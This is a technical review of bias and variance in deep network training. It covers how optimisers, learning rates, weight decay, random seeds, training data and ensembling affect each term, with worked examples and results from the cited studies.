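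Optimisation variance also fell as networks widened. Across eight ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, from a quarter of the normal width to twice the normal width, its correlation with test accuracy was −0.94. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy tends to rise with width, so anything that falls steadily with width will correlate strongly with accuracy. Comparing networks of different designs is a better test, and Zhang and colleagues found no strong correlation with accuracy across architectures as different as VGG and ResNet.

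Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a simpler stopping rule based on how many training images change predicted class from one epoch to the next. In their ResNet-18 experiments, this count reached its first minimum at about the epoch with the lowest test error, then rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels. The method requires no trial updates, only the previous epoch's predictions.

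A held-out set may be enough to decide when to stop training even if some of its labels are wrong. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, shows that in many typical settings, stopping on the accuracy measured against noisy labels gives nearly the best result. In the simplest case, where a fraction p of the held-out labels are replaced at random from ten classes, a network with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of (1 − p)a + p/10. At 20% noise this is 0.8a + 0.02, which is highest at the same epoch as a, apart from chance fluctuations. However, the held-out images can't be used for training, a drawback that optimisation variance was meant to avoid.

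## Do the optimiser and the learning rate change the conclusion?

Yang and colleagues trained their networks using stochastic gradient descent with an initial learning rate of 0.1, whereas Zhang and colleagues mainly used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam are both optimisers, which use the gradient of the loss (how much the loss would change with each parameter) to update the parameters. If either group's finding held only for its own optimiser and learning rate, we could conclude little from it about deep networks in general.

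### How each setting could affect bias and variance

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the order of the examples adds randomness, which can raise the variance. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step, usually 0.9, to each new one. This smooths out some of the randomness and lengthens steps by up to ten times when the gradient keeps a consistent direction, which can lower the bias sooner.

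Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If a gradient stays at 0.01, SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 moves the parameter by 0.00001 per step, or 0.0001 with momentum, while Adam moves it by about 0.001. Parameters with small gradients therefore change faster under Adam, so the network's bias could fall sooner, but the network could also fit wrong labels sooner.

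Training progresses further in a fixed number of epochs with a higher learning rate, which lowers the bias of a network that would otherwise be undertrained. A higher learning rate also makes the random part of each step larger. A larger batch makes the random part smaller, because it averages the gradient over more examples, but it leaves fewer steps per epoch.

A rough calculation combines the two effects. If η is the learning rate, B the batch size and S the variance of the gradient for a single example, each step adds a variance of η²S/B to the parameters. Covering a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total variance is proportional to ηS/B. Doubling the learning rate should therefore add about as much randomness as halving the batch size. The calculation ignores how later steps correct earlier ones.

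Randomness in the parameters matters only if it changes the predictions. Zhang and colleagues point out that quite different gradients can change a network's outputs in similar ways. In their experiments, gradient variance was a weaker guide to test accuracy than optimisation variance, which measures the effect on the outputs.

Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero at each step. This should make the copies more alike and so lower the variance. It can also keep them from fitting the real pattern closely, which raises the bias.

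### Four settings on noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues repeated their measurement of bias and variance during training using Adam at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, and SGD with a momentum of 0.9 at 0.01 and 0.001. They kept everything else the same, including the six pairings of network and dataset, so the four settings gave 24 pairs of bias and variance curves.

They conclude that variance was the main contributor to epoch-wise double descent in all of these experiments. This is good evidence that the finding is not specific to Adam or to one very small learning rate. However, they judge how closely variance followed the test error from the curves, and report no measure of it for each setting.

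Training was visibly unstable in one of the 24 cases, VGG11 on SVHN with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. In further runs with no label noise and with 10% label noise, test error stayed high for a long period early in training. Label noise cannot be the cause, since the problem also appeared without it. The learning rate was more likely too high for this network, because VGG11 did not have this problem with Adam at 0.0001.

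A failure of this kind can change whether the error counts as bias or variance. Suppose all five networks get stuck and predict "1" for every digit. The majority vote is then wrong on every digit except 1, and all the error is bias. If three of the networks recover and classify everything correctly, the vote is always correct, and the errors of the two stuck networks count as variance. In both cases, the error would be unrelated to double descent.

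The learning rate should also change the timing. In the linear model of Heckel and Yilmaz, bias and variance depend almost entirely on the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For a feature of scale 1, 250 steps of 0.001 leave 77.9% of the initial error in its coefficient, and 25 steps of 0.01 leave 77.8%. If deep networks behaved the same way, SGD at 0.001 would take all 250 epochs to get as far as SGD at 0.01 gets in 25. The two runs would then be at different stages of training at any given epoch, so the shapes of their curves are better evidence than their levels at one epoch.

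### Step size and network width

Neal and colleagues tested whether the fall in variance with width depends on SGD. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 100 MNIST digits, using full-batch gradient descent and L-BFGS instead. Both methods compute each step from the whole training set, so the order of the examples adds no randomness. L-BFGS also uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. Variance fell with width under both methods, so the effect does not require SGD's random batches, at least in small networks of this kind.

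The step size mattered more. On these 100 digits, the bias fell steadily only when they tuned the step size for each width, using random search and a separate validation set. With a step size of 0.01 for every width, they also describe a U-shaped variance curve, which means that the rise in variance that textbooks predict for large models returned.

Their explanation is that a learning rate of 0.01 suits some widths and not others, because wide and narrow networks have different loss surfaces and different amounts of gradient noise. They argue that a fair comparison should give each network its best learning rate.

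Tuning the step size at each width is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a well-trained wide network can do, but it doesn't help someone who widens a network without changing the other settings. Tuning also makes a falling curve more likely, because it picks the step size with the lowest validation error at each width, and that error includes both bias and variance. The tuning runs lasted 1,000 epochs and the final ones 10,000, so the chosen step sizes may not have been the best for the final runs.

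The problem seems to be limited to very small training sets. On the full datasets, Neal and colleagues used one step size for all widths, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the variance still fell as width increased. They also cite Park and colleagues (2019), who found that the best step size hardly changes with width as long as the networks are not too large.

### Weight decay

Yang and colleagues write that falling bias and unimodal variance appear robustly across architectures, datasets, loss functions and optimisers. The evidence for optimisers is thin, because all 16 experiments they list used SGD. The optimiser settings they list differ only in weight decay, which was 0.0005 in 15 experiments and 0.0001 in the other. Their result may well hold for Adam, but these experiments do not test it.

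In ResNet34s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each, the variance rose and then fell with width at both weight decays, but it was lower with the stronger one. This comparison rests on only five networks per width for each weight decay.

Their theoretical model shows what weight decay does to both terms. It is a network with two linear layers, in which the first keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the second, with a penalty on the squared size of its weights. The labels have no noise, and there are far more training examples than input dimensions. Let γ be the number of hidden units divided by the number of input dimensions, and λ the suitably scaled strength of the penalty. For γ below 1 and a small λ, their formulas give approximately

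squared bias = (1 − γ)² + 2γλ

variance = γ(1 − γ) − 2γλ

The penalty therefore moves error from variance to bias and at first leaves the total unchanged. It shrinks the output of every copy towards zero, which brings the copies closer together but takes their average further from the target. For a network with six hidden units for every ten input dimensions, the exact formulas give these values, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1:

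| Penalty λ | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 49% |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 42% |

In this model, weight decay alone can change which term is larger, while raising total error only slightly. Tuning the penalty for the lowest error would give a value close to zero and keep the larger variance. The result does not apply directly to a ResNet34, because the model is linear and has too few parameters to be overparameterised. But it shows that the architecture and dataset alone do not determine which term is larger.

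### Variance of predictions and variance of accuracy

Researchers who study optimisers often report how much test accuracy differs between training runs. This spread is a different quantity from the variance in the bias-variance decomposition, and it can be close to zero when that variance is large.

If two networks each misclassify five of 100 test images, both have an error of 5%, and the variance of their accuracy is zero. If they fail on the same five images, all the error is bias. If they fail on different images, ten images each get one right answer and one wrong one. With a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and these two networks treated as the only copies, the average score on each of the ten images is 0.5, so the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25. Averaged over all 100 images, each is 0.025, so half of the error is variance.

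Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how closely real networks behave like the second pair. Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

Almost none of this gap was a real difference in quality. Jordan split the test set into two halves and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, these networks beat the average by only 0.02 points. Whether a network classified one image correctly was nearly independent of whether it classified another correctly. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did.

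Independence links the two kinds of variance. Let ε be the fraction of runs that misclassify a given image. Whether a single run gets that image wrong then has a variance of ε(1 − ε). If the errors on n images are independent,

variance of accuracy = (1/n) × average of ε(1 − ε)

Accuracy is an average over 10,000 test images, which divides the variation between predictions by 10,000. Any variance of accuracy beyond the resulting amount is evidence that some runs really are better than others. Jordan used this excess to estimate that true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of test images, had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 points on the actual test set.

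These figures can also be used to estimate how much the predictions varied between runs. Removing the real differences and multiplying by 10,000 gives an average ε(1 − ε) of about 0.021. The error rate was 0.056, so if each answer is scored as right or wrong, about 38% of the error was seed variance, even though the runs were almost equally accurate.

### Learning rate, augmentation and accuracy between runs

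Jordan then trained 1,000 networks at each of 13 learning rates, doubling from about 0.001 to 4. A learning rate of 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the smallest differences between runs. At 1.0, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that the variance of true accuracy rose fivefold. Even so, the true accuracy of a typical run would differ from the average by less than a tenth of a point.

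Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that doesn't cause real differences in quality between runs. The evidence comes from one network and one dataset. It also concerns accuracy, so it does not show whether raising the learning rate increased or decreased variance's share of the test error.

A second experiment says more about the predictions themselves. Jordan weakened the training in two ways that lowered the average accuracy to the same 87.5%. One set of networks had no data augmentation, and the other had only a fifth of the training images. Accuracy varied over 3.5 times as much between runs (measured as variance) without augmentation. Ensembles of these networks also gained more:

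| Training | Error of one network | Error of the ensemble | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, no augmentation | 12.5% | 8.8% | 30% |
| A fifth of the images, with augmentation | 12.5% | 10.2% | 18% |

Networks with equal test error can therefore differ in their balance of bias and variance. Jordan suggests that one role of augmentation may be to reduce variance between runs. The size of the training set complicates the comparison, though, because all the networks in the second row learned from the same 10,000 images, and an ensemble cannot remove the errors caused by that selection. If each network had been trained on a fresh sample, the two rows might be closer.

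Some training is so unstable that true accuracy varies a great deal between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Jordan does not explain the difference, but notes that Mosbach and colleagues had earlier proposed changes to the optimiser to remedy the larger model's instability: raising the learning rate gradually at the start, training for longer at a lower rate, and correcting the first steps of Adam.

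### Tiny changes at the start of training

Training is particularly sensitive to small changes during its first steps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a ResNet-20, changed one copy very slightly, and trained both on CIFAR-10 with the same batches in the same order. They removed all other sources of randomness, including those in the hardware, so only the initial change could make the copies diverge.

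The main measure of separation was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line from one network's parameters to the other's. If both networks have a training loss of 0.1 and the loss peaks at 1.5 halfway between them, the barrier is 1.4. A barrier means the two networks have settled in different low-loss regions.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. A similarly small change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still separated the copies.

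Kwok and colleagues then varied the training settings:

| Change to the standard training | Effect on stability |
|---|---|
| Raise the learning rate gradually over the first 20% of training instead of 2% | More stable |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | More stable |
| AdamW (a version of Adam) at 0.003 instead of SGD at 0.1 | Less stable |
| Weight decay added to SGD | Less stable |

The first two results fit the rough calculation above, in which a lower learning rate and a larger batch both reduce randomness, although here the copies diverged even with identical batches. A wider, shallower network was more stable than the ResNet-20 under any of these settings. Adding the slower start made it even more stable, but a change at the very beginning of training still produced a barrier.

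The result for weight decay may be compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that more weight decay lowers the variance, although the two seem to conflict. A barrier describes the loss between two networks, while variance describes how far apart their predictions are. Two networks can sit in different regions and still classify most images alike, so weight decay could make runs separate more easily and also make their predictions more similar.

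The barrier and the variance are loosely related. When Kwok and colleagues compared the two ResNet-20s, the barrier was larger when the networks' internal features differed more. Averaging the two networks' outputs also improved accuracy more when their features were less alike. This pattern did not hold for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, so the barrier is not a reliable substitute for measuring the variance.

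### Can tuning change which term is larger?

Zhang et al., Neal et al. and Yang et al. report no optimiser or learning rate that changes whether bias or variance is larger in a trained image classifier, but none of them searched for one systematically. A systematic search would require tuning each optimiser separately, training on independent samples of the data, and comparing the share of error due to variance in networks with similar test errors.

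Under squared loss, changing the learning rate or weight decay could make variance larger than bias only if it made the average prediction underconfident on the test images. This condition doesn't apply to cross-entropy, so an optimiser that drives the output probabilities closer to 0 and 1 could make variance the larger term under cross-entropy while bias remains larger under squared loss.

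## Does the variance come from the data or from the random seed?

A network's variance comes partly from the training data (sampling variance) and partly from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples (seed variance). Separating the two may help explain why variance falls in wide networks, because one can fall without the other.

Neal and colleagues separated them using the law of total variance. Write D for the training set and S for the seed. Then

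sampling variance = Var(E[f | D])

seed variance = E[Var(f | D)]

Sampling variance is how much the network's predictions vary between training sets after averaging over seeds, and seed variance is how much they vary between seeds on a fixed training set, averaged over training sets.

Each of the two averages used ten seeds, which required training 100 networks with one hidden layer at every width. The results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were similar. Seed variance was substantial in narrow networks and fell steadily with width once the networks were overparameterised, while sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off. Wide networks therefore had low total variance, most of which was sampling variance.

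Two errors affect the estimate of sampling variance in opposite directions. An average over only ten seeds contains a tenth of the seed variance, which raises the estimate unless it is corrected, especially in narrow networks. Overlap between the bootstrap training sets lowers the estimate but does not affect the seed variance.

Neal and colleagues use linear regression to explain why sampling variance levels off. Suppose a model with N coefficients is trained on m examples with fixed inputs and label noise of variance v. If N is at most m, the variance averaged over the training inputs is v·N/m, so it grows with N, as in the textbook account. If N is larger than m, gradient descent can change the coefficients only in the directions that the examples span. There are at most m of these, so label noise contributes at most v, however large the model. In all other directions, the coefficients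 keep their random starting values, whose contribution to the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N for inputs of a given length.

This explains why variance stops growing, but the formula averages over the training inputs, and the variance can be much larger on new ones. With 100 examples, 90 coefficients and inputs from a standard normal distribution, the variance is 0.9v on the training inputs and 10v on new inputs. The variance on new inputs also peaks sharply near N = m, which the formula doesn't capture.

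"A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks" proves that seed variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of parameters, provided the predictions do not become more sensitive to the parameters as the network grows. The proof assumes that only a limited set of directions in parameter space matters for the task, and that training reaches the same values along them from any starting point. These assumptions exclude most of the ways the seed could matter in a deep network.

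### When the data and the seed interact

Adlam and Pennington pointed out that this split can attribute variance to the seed when the data are just as responsible. Suppose there are only two training sets and two seeds, and the four resulting networks give these predictions for one image:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Training set B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
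| Average over training sets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every prediction is 0.4 away from the overall average, so the variance is 0.16. The average over seeds is 0.5 for both training sets, so the sampling variance is zero and all 0.16 counts as seed variance. But we could equally well apply the law of total variance in the other order, averaging over training sets for each seed. The seed variance would then be zero, and all 0.16 would count as sampling variance.

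Neither answer is satisfactory, because the prediction depends on the combination of training set and seed. Adlam and Pennington therefore use three terms:

data alone: V(D) = Var(E[f | D])

seed alone: V(S) = Var(E[f | S])

interaction: V(D,S) = Var(f) − V(D) − V(S)

In the table, the data alone and the seed alone contribute nothing, and the interaction between them contributes 0.16. They prove that this is the only way to split the variance that treats all the sources alike and makes the terms for any group of sources add up to the variance that group explains. Statisticians call it the analysis of variance.

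Usually all three terms are present. If the four predictions were 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the total variance would be 0.03, and each term would be 0.01. Neal and colleagues' sampling variance is V(D), and their seed variance is V(S) plus the interaction, so they would attribute 0.01 to sampling and 0.02 to the seed. Splitting the variance in the opposite order would add the interaction to sampling instead and reverse these numbers.

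Their conclusion about wide networks holds despite this objection, because the order they chose gives sampling its smallest possible share of the variance, and that share was still the larger one. The fall in their seed variance is harder to interpret, since either the seed-alone term or the interaction could be falling. Telling these apart requires training every seed on every training set, as in the table, and averaging over seeds and over training sets separately.

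### Why the interaction peaks at the interpolation threshold

Adlam and Pennington calculated all the terms for their random-feature model, the network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights. They treated the inputs, the label noise and the starting weights as three separate sources of variance, which gives seven terms. In the limit they study, the terms for label noise alone and for label noise combined with the starting weights are zero. A wrong label can raise or lower a test prediction, depending on the input it belongs to, so its effect cancels in an average over inputs.

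Without a weight penalty, two of the remaining five terms grow without limit at the interpolation threshold. The first is the interaction of the inputs with the starting weights, and the second is the interaction of the inputs, starting weights and label noise. The bias and the other variance terms stay finite. Because the first interaction does not involve label noise, the test error peaks even with clean labels, and noise makes the peak higher.

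The smallest case, with one hidden unit and one training example, shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the example's label is 1 and the unit outputs h for it. The output weight must then be 1/h to fit the label. If h happens to be 0.01, the weight is 100, and a test input for which the unit outputs 0.5 gets a prediction of 50. If h is −0.01, the prediction is −50.

Whether h is close to zero depends on how the unit's starting weights line up with the training example. When h is close to zero, changing either the weights or the example would usually give it an ordinary value. The extreme predictions therefore come from particular combinations of weights and data, which makes them an interaction effect.

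Adding either a hidden unit or a training example removes the problem. With a second hidden unit that outputs 0.8 for the example, the smallest output weights that fit the label are about 0.016 and 1.25. With a second training example instead, also labelled 1, for which the original unit outputs 0.8, the best output weight is about 1.27. A model has to rely on a value near zero only when it has about as many hidden units as examples, so the peak appears where the model can just fit its data.

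The same example explains why averaging over either source removes the peak. Keep the training example and average over many sets of starting weights, with a tiny weight penalty so that the predictions stay finite. The predictions near 50 and −50 largely cancel. They also cancel if one keeps the starting weights and averages over many training examples. In general, if one trains a network for every combination of a seeds and b independent training sets and averages their predictions, the remaining variance is

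V(S)/a + V(D)/b + V(D,S)/(ab)

Averaging over more training sets or more seeds shrinks the variance from their interaction, and in Adlam and Pennington's simulations the peak in the test error shrank with it. For a fixed number of networks, the best ratio of training sets to seeds is V(D)/V(S), where V(D) is the variance from the data alone and V(S) is the variance from the seed alone. In their model, this usually means using more seeds than training sets for narrow networks and more training sets than seeds for wide ones. The formula requires fresh training sets, and bootstrap samples of a single dataset are not a full substitute.

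### A model in which the seed causes all the variance

Yang and colleagues study a two-layer linear network whose first layer keeps its random weights. Its variance also has a hump, but for a different reason. The correct output is a weighted sum of d inputs, and the hidden layer has p units, so the ratio of hidden units to input dimensions is γ = p/d. The training examples are clean and effectively unlimited.

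With unlimited data and a vanishing weight penalty, training finds the best output weights for the given hidden layer. One can think of the correct weights as an arrow in d dimensions. The hidden layer covers p of these dimensions, chosen at random, so the network learns the part of the arrow that lies within them and misses the rest. On average, the learned part contains a fraction γ of the arrow's squared length. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1,

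total error = 1 − γ

Averaging the learned arrows over many random hidden layers gives an arrow that points in the correct direction, because everything else cancels by symmetry, and has γ times the correct length. The central prediction is therefore γ times the right answer, which gives

squared bias = (1 − γ)²

variance = (1 − γ) − (1 − γ)² = γ(1 − γ)

Once γ reaches 1, the hidden layer covers every dimension. All copies then learn the correct weights exactly, and both terms are zero.

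| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 75% |

The variance share equals γ, so variance is the larger term whenever the hidden layer is more than half as wide as the input. All of the variance comes from the random first layer. With unlimited data, any two training sets give the same output weights for a given hidden layer, so V(D) and the interaction are both zero.

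The peak at γ = 0.5 is unrelated to an interpolation threshold, since no finite network can reach that threshold with unlimited data. The cause of a variance peak, like those in real ResNets, therefore can't be identified from the peak alone. The model also gives some reason to doubt Yang and colleagues' conjecture that regularisation lowers the variance in wide networks, because here the variance falls beyond γ = 0.5 even in the limit of zero penalty.

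They also plotted the model with limited data, from 0.15 to 1.5 training examples per input dimension. The bias still fell as width increased, and the variance still had one peak. The total error rose and then fell when examples were scarce, and fell steadily when they were plentiful.

### Networks that learn features

Neither of these two models trains its hidden layer. An ordinary network adjusts its hidden layers to the task, which researchers call feature learning. The amount of feature learning depends partly on the scale of the network's output. If the output is multiplied by a large number, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, and the hidden features barely change. Such a network is called "lazy" and behaves much like a model with fixed features. With a small multiplier, the weights must change much more, and so do the features.

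Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) compared the two regimes in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*. In their main experiments, three-layer networks learned polynomials that depend on a single direction in a ten-dimensional input. For each setting, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 sets of starting weights. Each training step used the whole training set, so the seed affected only the starting weights.

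Most of the variance came from the starting weights. Averaging over training sets hardly reduced the error, which means V(D) and the interaction were both small and V(S) was large. The share of the error from the starting weights grew with the size of the training set. Feature learning reduced this share, and networks that learned features needed more examples before it reached one half.

This is compatible with Neal and colleagues' finding that the variance in wide networks is mostly sampling variance. They kept the training data fixed and widened the network, whereas Atanasov and colleagues also kept the width fixed and added data. In the polynomial task, which has no label noise, the error of an infinitely wide network falls as 1/n² with n training examples. The variance from the starting weights is roughly proportional to 1/w in a network of width w, however many examples there are. This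 error and this variance are of similar size when n is proportional to the square root of w, so a network four times as wide needs only about twice as many examples before its starting weights cause half of the error.

Sampling variance is therefore likely to dominate when a network is very wide relative to the amount of data, and seed variance is likely to dominate when clean data are plentiful relative to the width. The unlimited-data model of Yang and colleagues is the extreme case of the latter. Seed variance can be large even when a network has more parameters than training examples. One of the networks in the polynomial experiments had about a million parameters and at most 10,000 training examples, and in its lazy version the starting weights caused most of the variance on large training sets.

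The square-root rule is specific to this task. Atanasov and colleagues expect that on realistic data, where error usually falls more slowly as the training set grows, a network of a given width would need more examples to reach the same point.

They also trained Wide ResNets with squared loss to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They used between 512 and 32,768 images, with five training sets of each size and 20 networks on each set. Lazy networks had a higher error at every size. Once the training sets were large enough, averaging over seeds helped the lazy networks more, so feature learning seems to reduce seed variance in convolutional networks too.

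This experiment is less informative about sampling variance. The largest training sets contained 32,768 of the 40,000 available images, so any two shared about four fifths of their images. Networks trained on such similar sets would agree more than networks trained on independent sets.

### A rough split for ResNet18

We can estimate all three terms for an ordinary ResNet18 from the disagreement rates that Jiang and colleagues measured. This works because, when each network predicts a single class, the rate at which two networks disagree equals the squared-loss variance due to whatever differs between them.

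When both the training data and the starting weights differ, the rate of 0.348 includes all three terms. When only the data differ, the rate of 0.354 includes every term except the starting weights alone. When only the starting weights differ, the rate of 0.307 includes every term except the data alone. Subtraction then gives the following estimates:

| Source of variance | Calculation | Estimate |
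|---|---|---|
| Starting weights alone | 0.348 − 0.354 | −0.006, or about zero |
| Training data alone | 0.348 − 0.307 | 0.041 |
| Interaction | 0.354 + 0.307 − 0.348 | 0.313 |

About 90% of the variance comes from the interaction between training set and seed, so these networks follow the pattern in the table with two training sets and two seeds. You can predict almost nothing about which class a network will choose for an image from its starting weights alone, and only a little more from its training set alone.

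Random-feature theory does not predict this. In Adlam and Pennington's model, the interaction becomes very large only near the interpolation threshold. These ResNet18s are far beyond it, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the rule of thumb requires. A more likely cause is unstable training. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single starting weight in a ResNet-20 was enough to lead to a different solution. Jiang and colleagues found that changing only the order of the examples produced almost as much disagreement as changing all the starting weights.

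By the definitions of Neal and colleagues, seed variance would make up about 88% of the total variance and sampling variance 12%. They found the reverse in wide networks with one hidden layer, so their result probably does not carry over to deep convolutional networks. The numbers are approximate, because the test error differed slightly between the groups of networks, and differences of half a percentage point mean little. A small change in probability can also flip a network's vote when two classes are nearly tied, so the variance of the probabilities themselves might split differently between seed and sampling.

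When only the seed varied, the bias-variance alignment that Chen and colleagues found hardly changed, as one would expect if most of the variance depended on the seed. But their plots use a logarithmic scale spanning several powers of ten, on which even halving the variance of every image would be a small shift. Chen and colleagues leave open how bias, variance and the strength of feature learning are related.

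### Theories of feature learning from 2026

Two papers from 2026 try to include feature learning in the theory. One of them, *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026), derives exact formulas for infinitely wide networks without nonlinear units. Bhandarkar and Hanin take one step of gradient descent, then fit a ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients) to the features in one of the layers. Because the network is infinitely wide, the starting weights cause no variance, so all of it comes from the data.

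They find that the training step multiplies the predictions of the ridge regression by a factor c of at least 1. The ridge penalty shrinks predictions towards zero, and feature learning partly reverses this. In the limit of many examples and input dimensions, c is the same for every training set. If the right answer is t and the original predictions have mean m and variance V, then after the step

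squared bias = (t − cm)²

variance = c²V

For example, suppose t is 1, m is 0.7 and c is 1.2. The squared bias falls from 0.09 to 0.026, while the variance rises by 44%. If V is 0.04, the total error falls from 0.13 to 0.083. If V is 0.20, the total error rises from 0.29 to 0.314. Stretching the predictions therefore helps only if they were not too noisy.

Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that, with a mild ridge penalty, feature learning lowers the bias and raises the variance compared with the same regression on the original features. Feature learning can reduce the lowest achievable error if the inputs vary strongly in one direction, the target depends on that direction, and the label noise is not too large. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, this kind of feature learning never beats a well-tuned ridge regression.

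Atanasov and colleagues found that feature learning reduces the variance due to the starting weights. This is compatible with the higher variance in this theory, which comes from the data. The theory also describes a single step in a linear network, which is far from the full training of a ResNet.

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) study networks whose features change throughout training. They divide the space of the network's outputs on its training examples into a signal channel, the directions in which training reduced the loss, and a reservoir, the directions in which it did not. They prove that label noise in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. Under squared loss, the test error then consists of a bias term and a variance term, and the variance term comes entirely from label noise in the signal channel.

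As an example of the reservoir, suppose the network always gives two almost identical training images the same output, and noise raises one label by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. The two errors pull the shared output equally in opposite directions, so they have no net effect on training. They remain as training error and leave the test predictions unchanged.

This result is of limited use for a network that has fitted every wrong label, because no training error remains and the noise must have passed through the signal channel. For that case, Litman and Guo argue separately that a real pattern in the data moves the predictions in the same direction at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to the training time. The random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of the time. Fitting noise also produces some steady movement, but under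 Litman and Guo's stability assumptions this movement weakens as the training set grows.

Their variance includes only the effect of label noise, so it is narrower than the variance in the experiments. They hold the inputs, the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed, so any variation these would cause counts as bias. When features change, the training path also depends on the noisy labels, so even the term they call bias can vary with the noise. Their variance is zero with clean labels, yet the ResNet18s of Jiang and colleagues disagreed about roughly a third of the test images with no added label noise.

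## How much error does averaging many networks remove, up to the scale of language models?

Averaging the predictions of several networks removes variance and leaves bias, so the improvement from an ensemble also measures variance. For language models, this improvement is the main evidence of variance, because hardly anyone trains a large model many times on separate datasets.

### The error of an average of K networks

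Train K networks independently, each on its own training set and with its own seed, and let g be the average of their predictions. Its distance from the central prediction m is the average of K separate deviations:

g − m = (1/K) · Σ(f − m)

Squaring the sum gives K squared deviations, each equal to the variance V on average, and the products of deviations from different networks. These products average to zero because the networks are independent. The variance of g is therefore K·V/K², or V/K. Since g has the same mean as a single network, its bias is unchanged, and

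expected squared error of the average = (t − m)² + V/K

If squared bias and variance are 0.06 each, one network has an expected error of 0.12, and the average of five networks has 0.06 + 0.012 = 0.072. Averaging more networks cannot bring the expected error below 0.06.

Networks that share one training set and differ only in the seed have part of their deviation in common, so the products average to the sampling variance instead of zero. This gives

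expected squared error of the average = squared bias + sampling variance + seed variance/K

Suppose that the variance of 0.06 consists of 0.04 from sampling and 0.02 from the seed:

| Number of networks | Error with separate training sets | Error with one shared training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.102 |
| Unlimited | 0.060 | 0.100 |

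A seed-only ensemble therefore measures the seed variance. Averaging K networks removes a fraction 1 − 1/K of it, so multiplying the improvement by K/(K − 1) gives the full seed variance. Here five networks improve the error by 0.016, so the seed variance is 0.016 × 5/4 = 0.02. The remaining 0.10 combines bias and sampling variance, which adding more networks cannot separate.

The formula is exact only for squared loss, and classification error has no such formula. Under cross-entropy, the closest equivalent is to average the networks' logits, the raw scores they convert into probabilities. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, and the improvement then follows roughly the same pattern.

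### Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

Rath-Manakidis, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2022), in *Reduction of Variance-related Error through Ensembling*, averaged ResNet18s and VGG11s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with label noise. They trained ResNet18s at many widths for up to 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise, then combined them in groups of four. In percentage points, the ensembles reduced the error most around the peak of double descent, as one would expect if the peak consists largely of variance. The reduction relative to a single network's error was not largest there.

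They also compared ensembles of six small ResNet18s with one network of the normal width:

| Networks | Total parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Six of width 6 | 0.6 million | 13.0% |
| Six of width 10 | 1.6 million | 11.6% |
| Six of width 12 | 2.4 million | 11.2% |
| Six of width 26 | 11.1 million | 9.2% |
| One of width 64 | 11.2 million | 13.1% |

The six networks of width 10 did better than the large network, although together they have only about a seventh as many parameters. Each has about 275,000 parameters, roughly half of what the rule of thumb requires for CIFAR-10, but Rath-Manakidis and colleagues place widths 10 and 12 at the interpolation threshold. The networks of widths 26 and 64 are clearly overparameterised.

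The comparison may flatter the ensembles. The large network had to cope with wrong labels under the same training settings as the small ones, and stronger regularisation might have helped it more. But the number of parameters alone cannot explain the result. When the researchers joined the small networks into a single model and trained it as one, it usually did worse than the same networks trained separately, though better than one large network. (The joined networks also saw identical batches, which would make them more alike.)

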